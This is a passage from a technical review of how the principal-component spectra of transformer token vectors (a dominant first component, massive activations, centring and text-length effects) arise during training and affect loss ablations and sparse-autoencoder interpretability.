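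Without centring, the leading component's share would therefore be about 45% at the last layer, close to the 41% estimated earlier for BERT. The MLPs' average output depends mainly on their weights, so it points in nearly the same direction in all 88 articles, and subtracting the pooled average removes most of it. Repeated words would still produce components with shares of around 4%, as Delisle and Tan found.

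One uncentred measurement of Pythia limits how dominant this direction can be. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tracked the entropy of X in two larger Pythia models from the first training step and saw compression only from around step 1,000. This is evidence against an untrained leading share of 99%, but not against one of 45%, because the 60-degree tokens have a leading share of 50.4% and their entropy is still 64% of the maximum.

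Architecture is a weaker explanation. GPT-2 and Pythia are both decoders that use GELU and normalise the input to each block, and Wu and colleagues describe a dominant singular value in GPT-2 too. The two models encode position differently, and Pythia computes attention and the MLP in parallel rather than in sequence. Neither difference would obviously eliminate a shared direction, although both could change its size. Computing the uncentred spectra of Delisle and Tan's three untrained networks would show how much of the gap is due to centring.

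### One text or many

Pooling tokens from different passages can hide a shared direction even without centring. Suppose all tokens within a passage have a cosine of 0.5 with each other, but tokens from different passages are perpendicular. A single 128-token passage then has a leading share of 50.4%. Delisle and Tan cut paragraphs to at most 128 tokens in other evaluations, and with that limit, 65,705 tokens would require at least 514 passages. Each passage's shared direction would then account for only about 0.1% of the pooled squared size.

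Subtracting the pooled average would barely change that figure, because the average contains only a small part of each passage's direction. Removing these directions would require centring each passage separately. Real passages are less distinct than this, since they share common words and, in an untrained network, the average MLP output. Pooling would therefore dilute only part of each passage's direction.

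In trained decoders, pooling has much less effect because the long vectors point in nearly the same direction in every text. The leading share in the middle layers therefore tends to be close to 100%, whether it is measured on a single uncentred prompt or on pooled, centred vectors.

### The length of the texts

The leading component's share of the variance in a trained network can also change greatly with the length of the texts. Delisle and Tan found that in the vectors from layer 6 of Pythia-160M, PC1 held 87.6% of the variance when the texts were 128 tokens long, 66.6% at 512 tokens and 33.0% at 2,049.

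This pattern would arise if every text had the same number of long tokens, regardless of its length. In a text four times longer, the proportion of long tokens would be a quarter as large, and so would the ratio of PC1's variance to the remaining variance, approximately. Multiplying this ratio by the text length should then give a constant. The table provides a check and includes two additional measurements from the experiment in which Delisle and Tan excluded first tokens. The last two columns and the average paragraph lengths are calculated from their figures.

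| Texts given to Pythia-160M | Average length in tokens | PC1 share | Ratio of PC1 to the rest | Ratio × length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs, cut at 128 tokens | 77 | 92.4% | 12.2 | 930 |
| Paragraphs, cut at 512 tokens | 102 | 91.1% | 10.2 | 1,040 |
| Chunks of 128 tokens | 128 | 87.6% | 7.1 | 910 |
| Chunks of 512 tokens | 512 | 66.6% | 2.0 | 1,020 |
| Contexts of 2,049 tokens | 2,049 | 33.0% | 0.49 | 1,010 |

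The product varies by only about 15% while the average length grows 27-fold. If ordinary tokens have length 1, the product is roughly the sum of the squared lengths of the long tokens in one text. A sum of 1,000 could come from one token of length about 32 or from two of length about 22 each.

The two paragraph measurements also show why reporting only a maximum length is not enough. Many paragraphs were short, so raising the limit from 128 to 512 tokens increased the average length by only a third. The PC1 share fell by only about one percentage point. In GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, the product differed by less than 3% between the two limits.

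The longest contexts also differ because they join several documents with end-of-text markers. Only 22 of the 100,000 tokens were such markers, but excluding them lowered the PC1 share from 33.0% to 31.6%.

Text length matters less when the long token has a larger norm. If its norm is 1,000 times that of each other token, going from 128 to 2,049 tokens lowers the leading share only from 99.99% to 99.8%. Text length also has little effect on the uncentred share of a direction that is equally present in all tokens, as with the 60-degree tokens.

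### One vector per text

Some analyses keep only the last token's vector from each text and stack these vectors as the rows of a matrix. In a decoder, only the last token can attend to the whole text, so its vector is a natural summary. But the resulting matrix describes how texts differ, not how the tokens within a text differ.

A matrix containing only the last-token vector from each text cannot detect rank collapse within texts. If all the tokens in each text had merged into a single vector, the matrix could still have full rank because that vector could differ between texts. If 128 prompts had nearly identical last-token vectors, the matrix would have one dominant direction, even if the earlier tokens in each prompt were well spread out.

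Taking only last tokens also excludes the first tokens. In GPT-2, where long vectors occur only at the first position, this should remove the leading component almost completely. In models that also produce long vectors at punctuation marks, the result depends on how the prompts end. LLaMA2-7B, for instance, has massive activations at the first full stop, which may be the last token of a one-sentence prompt. If every prompt ended this way, all the rows would be long and similar, and centring would remove most of what they share. If half the prompts ended in a full stop and half in an ordinary word, PC1 would mainly separate the two groups.

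### Spectra of layer-to-layer maps

Other spectra describe what a layer does to its input instead of the vectors themselves. Fu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, collect the token vectors from 2,000 sequences of Wikipedia text at two successive layers, H and H′, and centre both matrices. They then compute

T = H⁺H′,

where H⁺ is the pseudoinverse of H, a generalisation of the inverse to matrices that have none. T is the d × d matrix that best predicts the second layer's vectors from the first layer's by linear transformation, in the sense of least squared error. Its singular values measure how strongly the layer amplifies different directions.

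An example with two directions shows how much the spectra of T and X can differ. Suppose the input has singular values 10 and 0.1, and the layer leaves the first direction unchanged but scales the second by 10. The output then has singular values 10 and 1.

| Matrix | Singular value, first direction | Singular value, second direction | Leading share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input, H | 10 | 0.1 | 99.99%, first direction |
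| Output, H′ | 10 | 1 | 99%, first direction |
| Map, T | 1 | 10 | 99%, second direction |

The direction that dominates T is the minor one in both sets of vectors. If a layer changed nothing, every singular value of T would be 1, even if nearly all of X lay along one direction.

For GPT-2, Fu and colleagues report that T has an effective rank of 728 at layer 2, 323 at layer 3 and 756 at layer 11, out of a maximum of 768. They find a similar dip in the other decoders they tested but not in the encoder RoBERTa. The dip resembles the compression valley but is in a different quantity. At layer 6, the effective rank of T is 419, while PC1 holds about 97% of the variance of GPT-2's running vectors. Fu and colleagues also take their vectors after LayerNorm and before the skip connection, so their matrices do not describe the running vectors.

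Their effective rank counts the singular values above a chosen fraction of the largest, so it is not the entropy measure either, although they cite Roy and Vetterli for it. At layer 3 of GPT-2, the count falls from 507 to 64 when the cut-off rises from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹, but in the first two layers it hardly changes. The average across layers is 561 in the main results but 392 in the sensitivity test, which used fewer samples. Even for the same model, two estimates of T are therefore comparable only if they use the same cut-off and a similar amount of text.

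### Which untrained network?

An "untrained" network can be one with its starting weights or one whose trained weights have been replaced with random numbers. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared both kinds in Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One version used the released weights from before the first training step. Two others used new random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix, and one of these also replaced the embeddings.

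Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on each version. On several measures, the networks with matched weights resembled the trained model more closely than the freshly initialised network did, especially among the larger models. The researchers suspect this is because training greatly changes the size of the weights. They did not compute the spectrum of X, but weight size also affects it. In the rough calculation for Pythia-160M, doubling the standard deviation of every weight raises the average cosine at the last layer from 0.45 to almost 0.6.

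Matching the mean can also add a shared direction. In a 768 × 768 random matrix, a mean equal to 7% of the standard deviation produces a singular value as large as the largest one from the random part. In the MLP's second matrix, whose inputs have a positive average, a non-zero mean adds roughly the same amount to every coordinate of every token. The next LayerNorm removes this shift from the following block's input, but the shift remains in the running vector.

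Comparing a trained network with a freshly initialised one shows everything that training changed, including the size of the weights, while comparing it with a matched network shows only what depends on how training arranged them. Delisle and Tan used freshly initialised networks, so their comparison does not separate the effect of the weights' size from that of their arrangement. A matched network would probably not reproduce the leading component of trained Pythia, because that component requires MLPs that respond very strongly to a few particular tokens. Its own leading component could still have a large uncentred share because of a direction common to all its tokens. Training can therefore appear either to create a dominant direction or to remove one, depending on the baseline and on centring.

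### What a paper needs to report

A single concentration score cannot resolve these differences. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) shows that one such score depends on the spectrum only through the participation ratio. It measures how concentrated the spectrum is, but not which directions are responsible. To make a spectrum comparable with others, a paper needs to state:

- **The vectors:** the layer, whether they come before or after normalisation, and whether X contains every token or one per text.
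- **The texts:** how many the analyst pooled, their average length, and the treatment of start tokens and separators.
- **Centring:** whether the analyst subtracted an average, over one text or the whole pool, and what fraction m of the squared size it held.
- **The formula:** including whether its weights are σ or σ², and any cut-off.
- **The leading pattern u₁:** or at least how much of the leading component comes from the few longest tokens.
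- **The untrained baseline:** how the analyst drew the weights, how many random seeds there were, and whether dropout was off.

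## When during training does the trained spectrum appear?

In Pythia, the dominant direction among a text's token vectors appears by around step 1,000 of 143,000, less than 1% of the way through training. Other spectra keep changing for much longer. The effective rank of a matrix with one vector per text, instead of one per token, falls, rises two- to threefold and then falls again.

### The first thousand steps

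Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran one school mathematics problem through Pythia-410M, 6.9B and 12B at nine points in training, from step 1 to step 143,000. After every layer they recorded the entropy of X, the proportion of heads with an attention sink at the first token, and the length of that token's vector. Low entropy, attention sinks and a very long first-token vector appeared together around step 1,000 and lasted until the end of training.

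The second checkpoint measured was step 1,000, so the measurements can't show which of the three came first. A finer test would be easy, because Pythia's public checkpoints include every power of two up to step 512.

The long vectors keep growing after the spectrum has changed. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues, 2025) tracked the ratio of the largest coordinate to the median in nine Pythia models, averaged over ten texts. The models had no massive activations at the start of training. In the middle layers, the ratio grew roughly with the logarithm of the step number and was still rising when training ended. In the first one to three layers and the last one or two, it usually peaked within 60,000 steps and then declined.

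These ratios give a rough idea of the final spectra. If the coordinates of an ordinary Pythia-1.4B vector follow a normal distribution, the vector's length is about 67 times the median magnitude of its 2,048 coordinates. A vector with a single coordinate 2,350 times the median is therefore about 35 times as long as an ordinary one. The last column of the table assumes a 128-token text with one such long vector and all token vectors perpendicular to each other.

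| Model | Largest coordinate relative to the median | Implied relative length | Leading share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 83 | 5 | 16% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,350 | 35 | 91% |
| Pythia-12B | 3,200 | 30 | 88% |

The smallest model may therefore never develop a strongly dominant direction, which fits the shallower entropy valleys that Skean and colleagues found in small Pythia models. In the last layers, the ratio peaks early in training and later declines, which suggests that the valley develops before the spectrum broadens near the output.

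Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues fitted all these curves with one five-parameter formula, which explained 98% of the variation on average. The formula is compact, but five parameters can fit many smooth curves, and the researchers do not explain why training would follow this formula.

### Contraction, expansion and contraction again

Li and colleagues studied a different matrix, made up of the centred last-layer vectors of the last token in each of 15,000 web texts of up to 512 tokens. They computed its effective rank, with weights of σ², and its decay exponent at successive checkpoints of Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and of OLMo-2 1B and 7B. The training loss fell almost steadily, but the spectrum went through three phases.

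| Phase, as named in the paper | Effective rank | What happens at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Warmup | falls rapidly | the learning rate is still rising |
| Entropy-seeking | rises two- to threefold | predictions increasingly match the statistics of short phrases |
| Compression-seeking | falls | most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions |

The phases also appeared in intermediate layers, on other datasets, and with different numbers and lengths of texts. More phases may follow, since OLMo-2 7B showed signs of further expansion and contraction late in training.

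At step 1,000, OLMo-2 7B produced repetitive text with little connection to the prompt. This may explain the initial contraction. A model that has learned little beyond which tokens are common makes similar predictions after every text, so its last-token vectors need to differ in only a few ways.

To measure how well the Pythia models had learned short phrases, Li and colleagues compared each model's probabilities with those of an "∞-gram" model, which finds the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurs in the training data and counts which tokens follow it there. On TriviaQA, about 89% of these runs were at most five tokens long. The match between the two sets of probabilities peaked late in the expansion, then levelled off or declined slightly. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose sharply at about that point, whereas accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved during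 both the expansion and the contraction that followed.

Li and colleagues suggest that the models first learn short-range patterns and then learn to use longer contexts. The timing is consistent with this, but they acknowledge that the evidence is mainly correlational. Anything that improves late in training will coincide with the second contraction. Across the checkpoints of six models, the correlation between SciQ accuracy and effective rank ranged from −0.62 to −0.89. But accuracy also improved while the effective rank was rising, so better answers don't always require a lower rank.

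### Why one matrix can expand while the other stays concentrated

The expansion is compatible with the early and lasting compression in Pythia because the two were measured on matrices with different rows. Suppose the first token's vector is so long that the leading share is 88% in every text. A matrix of last tokens contains none of these first-token vectors. If its rows spread evenly over 50 directions at one checkpoint and 100 at a later one, its effective rank doubles while the leading share within each text stays at 88%.

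The choice of layer adds to the difference, because Li and colleagues' main curves come from the last layer, and late blocks have typically cancelled the massive values by then.

The word "compression" therefore has two meanings in this literature. In Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues' paper, it mostly reflects one token in a text having a very long vector, while in Li and colleagues' paper, it means that vectors from different texts vary in fewer directions. Both begin very early in Pythia's training, but that is weak evidence of a common cause.

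### A small model of the three phases

Li and colleagues reproduced the sequence in a much simpler network, which multiplies its input by one matrix to get a feature vector, then multiplies that vector by another matrix to get a score for each class. They trained it with cross-entropy, the loss that language models use. All three phases appeared when some classes were more common than others and there were more classes than feature dimensions. Language models meet both conditions, since word frequencies are very uneven and the vocabulary is much larger than the number of feature dimensions.

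The simple network separated the common classes first, and its features then spread out. When it began to separate the rare classes, it had no unused dimensions, so it reused existing directions, and the leading one grew fastest. When the classes were equally common, or the network had enough dimensions, the effective rank kept rising after the initial phase. Replacing cross-entropy with squared error also removed the final contraction.

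The accompanying theorem explains less than the simulation. It gives the growth rate of each singular value as

dσᵢ/dt = ηgᵢσᵢ,

leaving aside the sign, where η is the learning rate and gᵢ depends on the network's current errors. Li and colleagues conclude that dominant directions are more likely to encode new information. But growth in proportion to size doesn't concentrate a spectrum by itself. If g is the same for every direction, singular values of 10 and 5 grow to 20 and 10, and the leading share stays at 80%. The contraction requires a larger g for the leading direction, which happened in the simulation but doesn't follow from the theorem.

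### After pretraining

The last-token spectrum changes again when developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant. Li and colleagues followed Tülu 3.1, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, through three stages. The effective rank rose during supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers, and during direct preference optimisation, which trains it to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. It fell during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards the model for answers that pass a program's check.

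After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved more competition mathematics problems than before when allowed 16 attempts at each, but fewer when allowed 256. Li and colleagues link the lower effective rank to less varied answers. One sequence of training stages can't establish that link, because the rewards could have caused both changes separately.

They also fine-tuned successive checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B on two chat datasets and compared the resulting assistants. With more pretraining, the effective rank rose and the win rate of one assistant over the other fell from 14% to 9%. They interpret this as greater sensitivity to the choice of fine-tuning data. The rise in effective rank also shows that longer pretraining doesn't always lower it.

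### Power laws before and after training

Some researchers track only how fast the spectrum decays. Liu, Paquette and Sous (2025), in *Evolution of the Spectral Dimension of Transformer Activations*, found that the spectra of hidden activations follow power laws with exponents below 1. These exponents gradually increased from layer to layer and during fine-tuning, and larger exponents tended to go with better generalisation. The exponents of the gradient spectra decreased with depth.

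The meaning of an exponent below 1 depends on whether it describes eigenvalues or singular values. With 768 values and an exponent of 0.8, the largest eigenvalue makes up about 7% of the eigenvalue sum if the exponent describes eigenvalues, and about 44% if it describes singular values. Both shares are far below the 90% or more found in the middle layers of many decoders. A power law of this kind can describe the rest of such a spectrum, or the spectrum of a set of token vectors without extremely large norms, but not the leading component.

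Pretraining seems to lower the exponent. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fits power laws to the covariance eigenvalues of activations before and after training and finds that the exponent decreases, often to below 1. Liu and colleagues' finding that the exponent increases during fine-tuning is compatible with this, because fine-tuning starts from a trained network. Comparing only the start and end of pretraining would also miss a sequence like Li and colleagues' three phases.

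A power-law spectrum can appear without training. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) passes small photographs from CIFAR-10 through a random network with four hidden layers and finds that the spectrum at every layer is close to a power law. The photographs already have such a spectrum, and the random layers largely preserve it. The decay became slightly flatter with depth, whereas Liu and colleagues found that it became steeper in transformers. The change in the exponent with depth is therefore more informative about training than the presence of a power law, though the two networks also differ in architecture.

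### A vision transformer that only expanded

*Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-I* reports a steady expansion in an image model. The study trained ViT-Small/16, a 12-layer vision transformer with 384 coordinates per token, for 100 epochs (passes through the data) on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. After each epoch, it pooled the 197 tokens of each of 1,000 validation images into one centred matrix. In nearly all layers, the effective rank rose and the leading share fell, quickly at first and then more slowly. The embeddings changed little. The final vector of the CLS token, an extra token whose output the model uses to choose a category, changed the most.

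The image model may have shown no later contraction because it lacks both of the conditions that produced one in Li and colleagues' simple network. The categories in ImageNet-100 are similar in size, and 384 coordinates are more than enough for 100 categories. This is only one case consistent with that explanation, and the image model differs from language models in many other ways. An initial contraction could have gone unnoticed if it ended within the first epoch.

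The study suggests that tokens become more distinct, that the model learns more meaningful features, or that its coordinates become less redundant, but it doesn't test these explanations. As evidence of less redundancy, it cites a more diagonal covariance matrix, which means the coordinates became less correlated. Less correlation doesn't guarantee a flatter spectrum, though. If the covariance matrix is diagonal with entries 100, 1 and 1, the coordinates are uncorrelated, yet one direction holds 98% of the variance.

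In *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-II*, a follow-up on the same type of model, Kapil and Upla (2026) found that the layers' representations became less similar to one another during training. The layers were therefore not all spreading out in the same way.

Expansion is not a general rule for image models either, since Delisle and Tan found a PC1 share of 96% in DINOv2-base.

### Why might learning favour a few directions?

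*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* proposes that word frequency and the geometry of gradients together concentrate representations. It assumes that the vectors for a token lie near a smooth curved surface. At a small distance t from a point on the surface, the surface deviates from the tangent plane at that point by an amount of order t². With a curvature of 1, the deviation at a distance of 0.1 is about 0.005. The gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of error signals multiplied by the matrix's inputs, so the weights receive much smaller updates in the directions of curvature than in the tangent directions. The paper suggests that this difference could reinforce itself as the network relies more on the tangent directions.

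Frequency matters in this account because frequent tokens are supposed to have a smaller t. As evidence, the paper measures how far each token's embedding is from its average position across training checkpoints. In Pythia and SmolLM2, both decoders, frequent tokens stayed closer to their average positions, with a correlation of about −0.5 between distance and the logarithm of frequency. In two sizes of EuroBERT, an encoder, the correlations were −0.2 and +0.1.

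This is indirect evidence at best, because it measures how much an embedding moves during training, while the vectors that reach later layers also vary with context. A common word such as "the" could have a stable embedding and still produce widely varying vectors, because it occurs in so many contexts.

The main test covers ten models. For each layer and selected token, it takes the principal directions of activations from the first 30% of training and measures how much of the gradient's squared norm lies along them, compared with the same number of perpendicular directions. Early in training, the principal directions often had more than ten times as much of the squared norm per dimension. This ratio usually fell later, for example from 59 to 22 in the middle layer of OLMo-1B and from 21 to 2.3 in that of EuroBERT-610M, but it rose from 66 to 337 in ModernCamemBERT, a French encoder. Removing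 the principal directions usually made the remaining gradient more even than removing the perpendicular ones did.

A high ratio is partly built into the calculation. The test uses the matrix

B = Σ δⱼ(xⱼ − μ)ᵀ,

where xⱼ is the activation vector at position j, μ is the average activation and δⱼ is the error signal. Suppose that the error signals are random and unrelated to the activations. The expected squared size of B along any direction is then proportional to the variance of the activations along it. Principal directions have the most variance by definition, so they would receive the largest gradients even if training had no further preference for them.

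The test therefore supports the idea that gradients are largest where activations already vary most, which could plausibly amplify an existing imbalance. It doesn't show that curvature or word frequency is responsible. Shuffling the error signals across positions would be a better baseline, because it keeps the variance of the activations but breaks any specific link between activations and errors.

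The late results are also hard to interpret because the principal directions come from early activations. A lower ratio could mean that the gradients have become more even or that the activations have moved to new directions.

The test also covers too long a period to explain how the valley begins. The first 30% of Pythia's training ends at about step 43,000, long after the first token's vector has become dominant. Word frequency is also unlikely to explain that vector, since the first token of a text can be almost any word. The proposed mechanism is more relevant to how ordinary tokens spread over the remaining directions.

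## What do the leading component and the rest of the spectrum do for the model?

In trained decoders, the leading component (PC1) acts mostly as a fixed signal that later layers depend on, while the other directions carry nearly everything specific to the text. The best evidence comes from Delisle and Tan, who deleted PC1 from running models and measured how much it can predict on its own.

### Deleting PC1

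Delisle and Tan edited the token vectors at each model's middle layer and recorded the loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the actual next token. When the loss rises by 1 nat, p typically falls by a factor of about 2.7.

A token's coefficient on PC1 is how far its vector extends along that direction. The first edit replaces every coefficient with the average over all tokens. The second replaces each coefficient with the average over tokens at the same position, so first tokens keep a typical first-token value. For comparison, the last two columns give the loss after removing PC2 or a random direction.

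| Model | Unedited | PC1 at overall mean | PC1 at position mean | Without PC2 | Without a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.93 | 4.73 | 3.93 | 4.22 | 3.94 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.15 | 3.69 | 3.29 | 3.17 | 3.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.60 | 2.75 | 2.60 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.58 | 8.44 | 4.44 | 2.58 | 2.59 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.76 | 3.09 | 2.76 | 2.67 | 2.76 |

Qwen suffers most from the first edit. The typical probability of the right token falls from 7.6% to 0.02%.

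Position averages undo almost all the damage in GPT-2, Llama and Gemma. The coefficient these models need at each position is therefore nearly the same in every text, so it can't carry information about the text's content. This fits the earlier finding that the long vectors in GPT-2 and Llama occur only at the first position.

Position averages undo about two-thirds of the damage in Qwen and between 26% and 74% in the three Pythia models. Qwen and Pythia also have long vectors at later positions, and where these fall depends on the text. This dependence could still be slight, because the position average might lose only the information about whether each token's vector is one of the long ones.

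The size of Qwen's loss is also partly due to the method. About 1.9% of Qwen's tokens have vectors roughly 200 times as long as the others, so the average coefficient is about four times the length of an ordinary token. Setting every coefficient to this average shortens the long tokens, but it also gives each ordinary token a PC1 component about four times its own length. The next normalisation shrinks the token's original content to about a quarter of its usual size. In GPT-2, the added component is only about two-thirds of an ordinary token's length. Using separate averages for long and ordinary tokens would avoid this.

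The results for PC2 show that a component's variance is a poor guide to its importance for the model's predictions. PC2 accounts for at most about 3% of GPT-2's variance, yet removing it harms the predictions more than a third as much as the first edit to PC1 does. In Gemma-2-9B, removing PC2 slightly improves the predictions.

### Deleting PC1 at its source

Delisle and Tan also removed the PC1 part from the output of one early MLP. This should leave ordinary tokens almost unchanged, since the MLP writes little along PC1 for them. In another run, they restored the original coefficient at the middle layer.

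| Model | MLP edited (layers from 0) | Unedited | PC1 removed from MLP output | PC1 restored at middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | layer 2 | 3.93 | 3.91 | 3.93 |
| Pythia-1.4B | layer 3 | 3.15 | 3.81 | 3.81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | layer 1 | 2.60 | 10.91 | 10.82 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | layer 3 | 2.58 | 10.11 | 10.38 |

A model that gave all of the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama's vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of 11.8, so the edited Llama predicts tokens about as well as uniform guessing. Removing a random perpendicular direction from the same MLP output changed the loss by less than 0.001.

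Restoring PC1 at the middle layer doesn't help Llama or Qwen, so the damage occurs in earlier layers. The likely cause is the loss of attention sinks, which also disappeared when Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues edited an early MLP in Llama 3 8B. Heads without a sink probably mix information that they would normally keep separate.

This edit does not harm GPT-2, perhaps because another MLP supplies enough of the component. Not every transformer needs a dominant PC1. In work by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, models without massive activations predicted text as well as models with them. Llama and Qwen depend on PC1 because their other weights adapted to it during training.

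### What PC1 can predict

If PC1 is mostly a fixed signal, it should predict little about individual tokens. Delisle and Tan tested this by fitting linear regressions on one set of articles and evaluating them on another. The scores below are R², the fraction of a quantity's variation that the regression explains on the new articles. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average every time. Each range covers eight models.

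| Quantity predicted | PC1 alone | Vector without PC1 | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the current token (log) | 0.00–0.01 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.92–0.95 |
| Position in the text (log) | 0.17–0.26 | 0.68–0.95 | 0.92–0.99 |
| Model's uncertainty about the next token | 0.02–0.06 | 0.60–0.78 | 0.62–0.76 |
| Surprisal, −ln p of the actual next token | 0.02–0.32 | 0.19–0.34 | 0.20–0.55 |
| Attention to the first token in the next layer | 0.00–0.13 | 0.21–0.94 | 0.19–0.94 |

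The comparison between the first two columns favours the rest of the vector, because PC1 is one number per token and the rest is hundreds or thousands. A fairer comparison is with other single directions. Delisle and Tan scored 32 random directions perpendicular to PC1 and used the 95th percentile as a benchmark. For token frequency, this benchmark was between 0.02 and 0.11, higher than PC1's score in every model.

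PC1 does better on position, but mostly because it marks the first token. In a text of 77 tokens, about the average paragraph length in these experiments, a variable equal to 1 for the first token and 0 for the rest would explain about 18% of the variation in log position. PC1 explains between 17% and 21% in seven of the eight models.

The high score of 0.32 for surprisal comes from Llama and probably has the same cause. Llama's long vector belongs to the start token, where the model predicts the first word of the paragraph without any earlier text. Surprisal is usually high at that position, so a variable that identifies the start token explains much of the variation. The score is 0.02 in GPT-2, which has no start token in these runs.

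PC1 predicts little about attention to the first token, even though the long vector creates the sink, because these regressions leave out the first position and how strongly an ordinary token attends to the sink depends on that token's own query. The information for the query comes almost entirely from directions other than PC1.

Linear regression can miss weak patterns in PC1, because the few tokens with long vectors dominate the fit. In Pythia-1.4B, the size of the PC1 coefficient has a rank correlation of about 0.54 with token frequency, even though linear regression gives an R² of only 0.002. Ordinary tokens therefore differ slightly but systematically along PC1. The model can represent frequency without PC1, since the rest of the vector predicts it with an R² of 0.93.

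Classification tests support the same conclusion. Delisle and Tan trained simple classifiers on averaged token vectors to recognise the sentiment, topic or emotion of short texts in four datasets. Accuracy averaged 79–86% with the whole vector, and removing PC1 changed it by less than 0.2 percentage points in every model. With PC1 alone, accuracy was 38–40%, compared with about 35% for guessing if all classes were equally common. So the information that distinguishes texts lies almost entirely in the other components, which hold about 0.1% of the variance in Qwen.

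### Why explained variance misleads

This matters for sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to interpret a model's internal vectors. A sparse autoencoder learns several thousand directions, called features, and rebuilds each token's vector as a weighted sum of a few of them, 64 in most of Delisle and Tan's experiments. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something meaningful in the text. They usually measure an autoencoder's quality by the fraction of variance that the rebuilt vectors explain.

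The error in a rebuilt vector has a part along PC1 and a part perpendicular to it, and their squared lengths add up. Let U be the unexplained fraction of the total variance, U₁ the unexplained fraction of the variance along PC1, and U′ the unexplained fraction of everything else. PC1 has a share p₁ of the variance, so

U = p₁U₁ + (1 − p₁)U′.

Autoencoders rebuild PC1 almost perfectly, because an error there would cost so much. Setting U₁ to zero and rearranging gives

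U′ ≈ U / (1 − p₁).

For Qwen-2.5-7B, p₁ is 99.888%, so the error outside PC1 is about 890 times as large as the reported error.

| Model | Share of PC1 | Unexplained, all variance | Unexplained, outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% |

Qwen's autoencoder explains 99.96% of the variance, but the average vector and each token's PC1 coefficient would explain 99.89% on their own. The autoencoder fails to explain a third of the variance outside PC1. Total explained variance, the usual score, also ranks the models wrongly. It puts Gemma's autoencoder far below the other three, although Gemma's does better outside PC1 than Llama's and Qwen's.

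Not every published autoencoder has this problem. For those released with Qwen3-8B, the error outside PC1 was typically about 99 times the total error, but leaving out the 0.8% of tokens with the longest vectors reduced the ratio to about 1.03 at the early and middle layers tested. OpenAI's autoencoders for GPT-2 normalise every vector first, and their ratio is also about 1.03.

### Important features that change from run to run

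PC1 also distorts which features researchers choose to study. They often rank features by how much removing each one raises the loss. Delisle and Tan trained several autoencoders on the same activations from different random starts. In the models most affected, on average about 47 of the 50 top-ranked features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

The reason is that autoencoders can rebuild a single direction in infinitely many ways. Suppose a token's vector is (a, 0, 0), which lies along PC1. One autoencoder might have the features (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0), each with weight a/1.2. Their second coordinates cancel, and the sum is (a, 0, 0). Another might use (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8) with the same weights and get the same sum. A feature from the first pair has a cosine of 0.36 with either feature in the second, below the 0.7 that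 Delisle and Tan require for a match.

Removing one feature from the first pair leaves the other, which gives (a/2, ±0.67a, 0). This vector has lost half of PC1 and gained a large component unrelated to the text. For a token whose vector is 200 times longer than the others, this spurious component is more than a hundred times the length of an ordinary vector. The removed feature then looks essential, although another run would have used a different one.

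To test this explanation, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top-ranked feature perpendicular to PC1. This reproduced 88–100% of the damage in four models. They also added a penalty on the size of the weights. In the example, the pair needs a total weight of 1.67a, whereas one feature along PC1 would need only a, so the penalty favours features that point more directly along PC1. In GPT-2, the penalty raised the proportion of top-50 features with a match from 6% to 95%, and reconstruction was about as good as before.

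### Training without PC1

A more direct remedy is to subtract PC1 from the vectors before training the autoencoder and add it back to the output, so that the language model still receives it. The table shows the results without and with this step. Added loss is the increase in the language model's loss when it continues from the rebuilt vectors instead of its own.

| Model | Top-50 features with a match | Unexplained outside PC1 | Added loss, nats |
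|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5% → 73% | 14.1% → 13.7% | 0.081 → 0.074 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5% → 94.5% | 25.5% → 24.3% | 0.089 → 0.086 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6% → 99.5% | 33.0% → 21.8% | 0.115 → 0.065 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92% → 94.5% | 21.7% → 21.5% | 0.080 → 0.078 |

Qwen improves most because its standard autoencoder uses so much of its capacity for PC1. On tokens with very long vectors, about 63 of the 64 active features are at least partly aligned with PC1 in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen. On ordinary tokens, about three features are in GPT-2 and 27 in Qwen. Storing an extra number for PC1 doesn't explain the gain, since a Qwen autoencoder with 63 active features plus PC1 kept 99% of the gain.

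The most important features become reproducible, but across the whole dictionary, the proportion of features with a match stayed between 44% and 68% in the models tested. An autoencoder's features can therefore vary between runs for reasons unrelated to PC1.

Whether the new features are more useful depends on the task. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" by editing five of the top 50 features. The success rate rose from zero to 37.5% in Pythia-1.4B but reached only 2% in Qwen. Language models' descriptions of the top features became more accurate for GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen and less accurate for Llama and Gemma-2-2B. Average accuracy in classification from 20 selected features changed by less than one percentage point.

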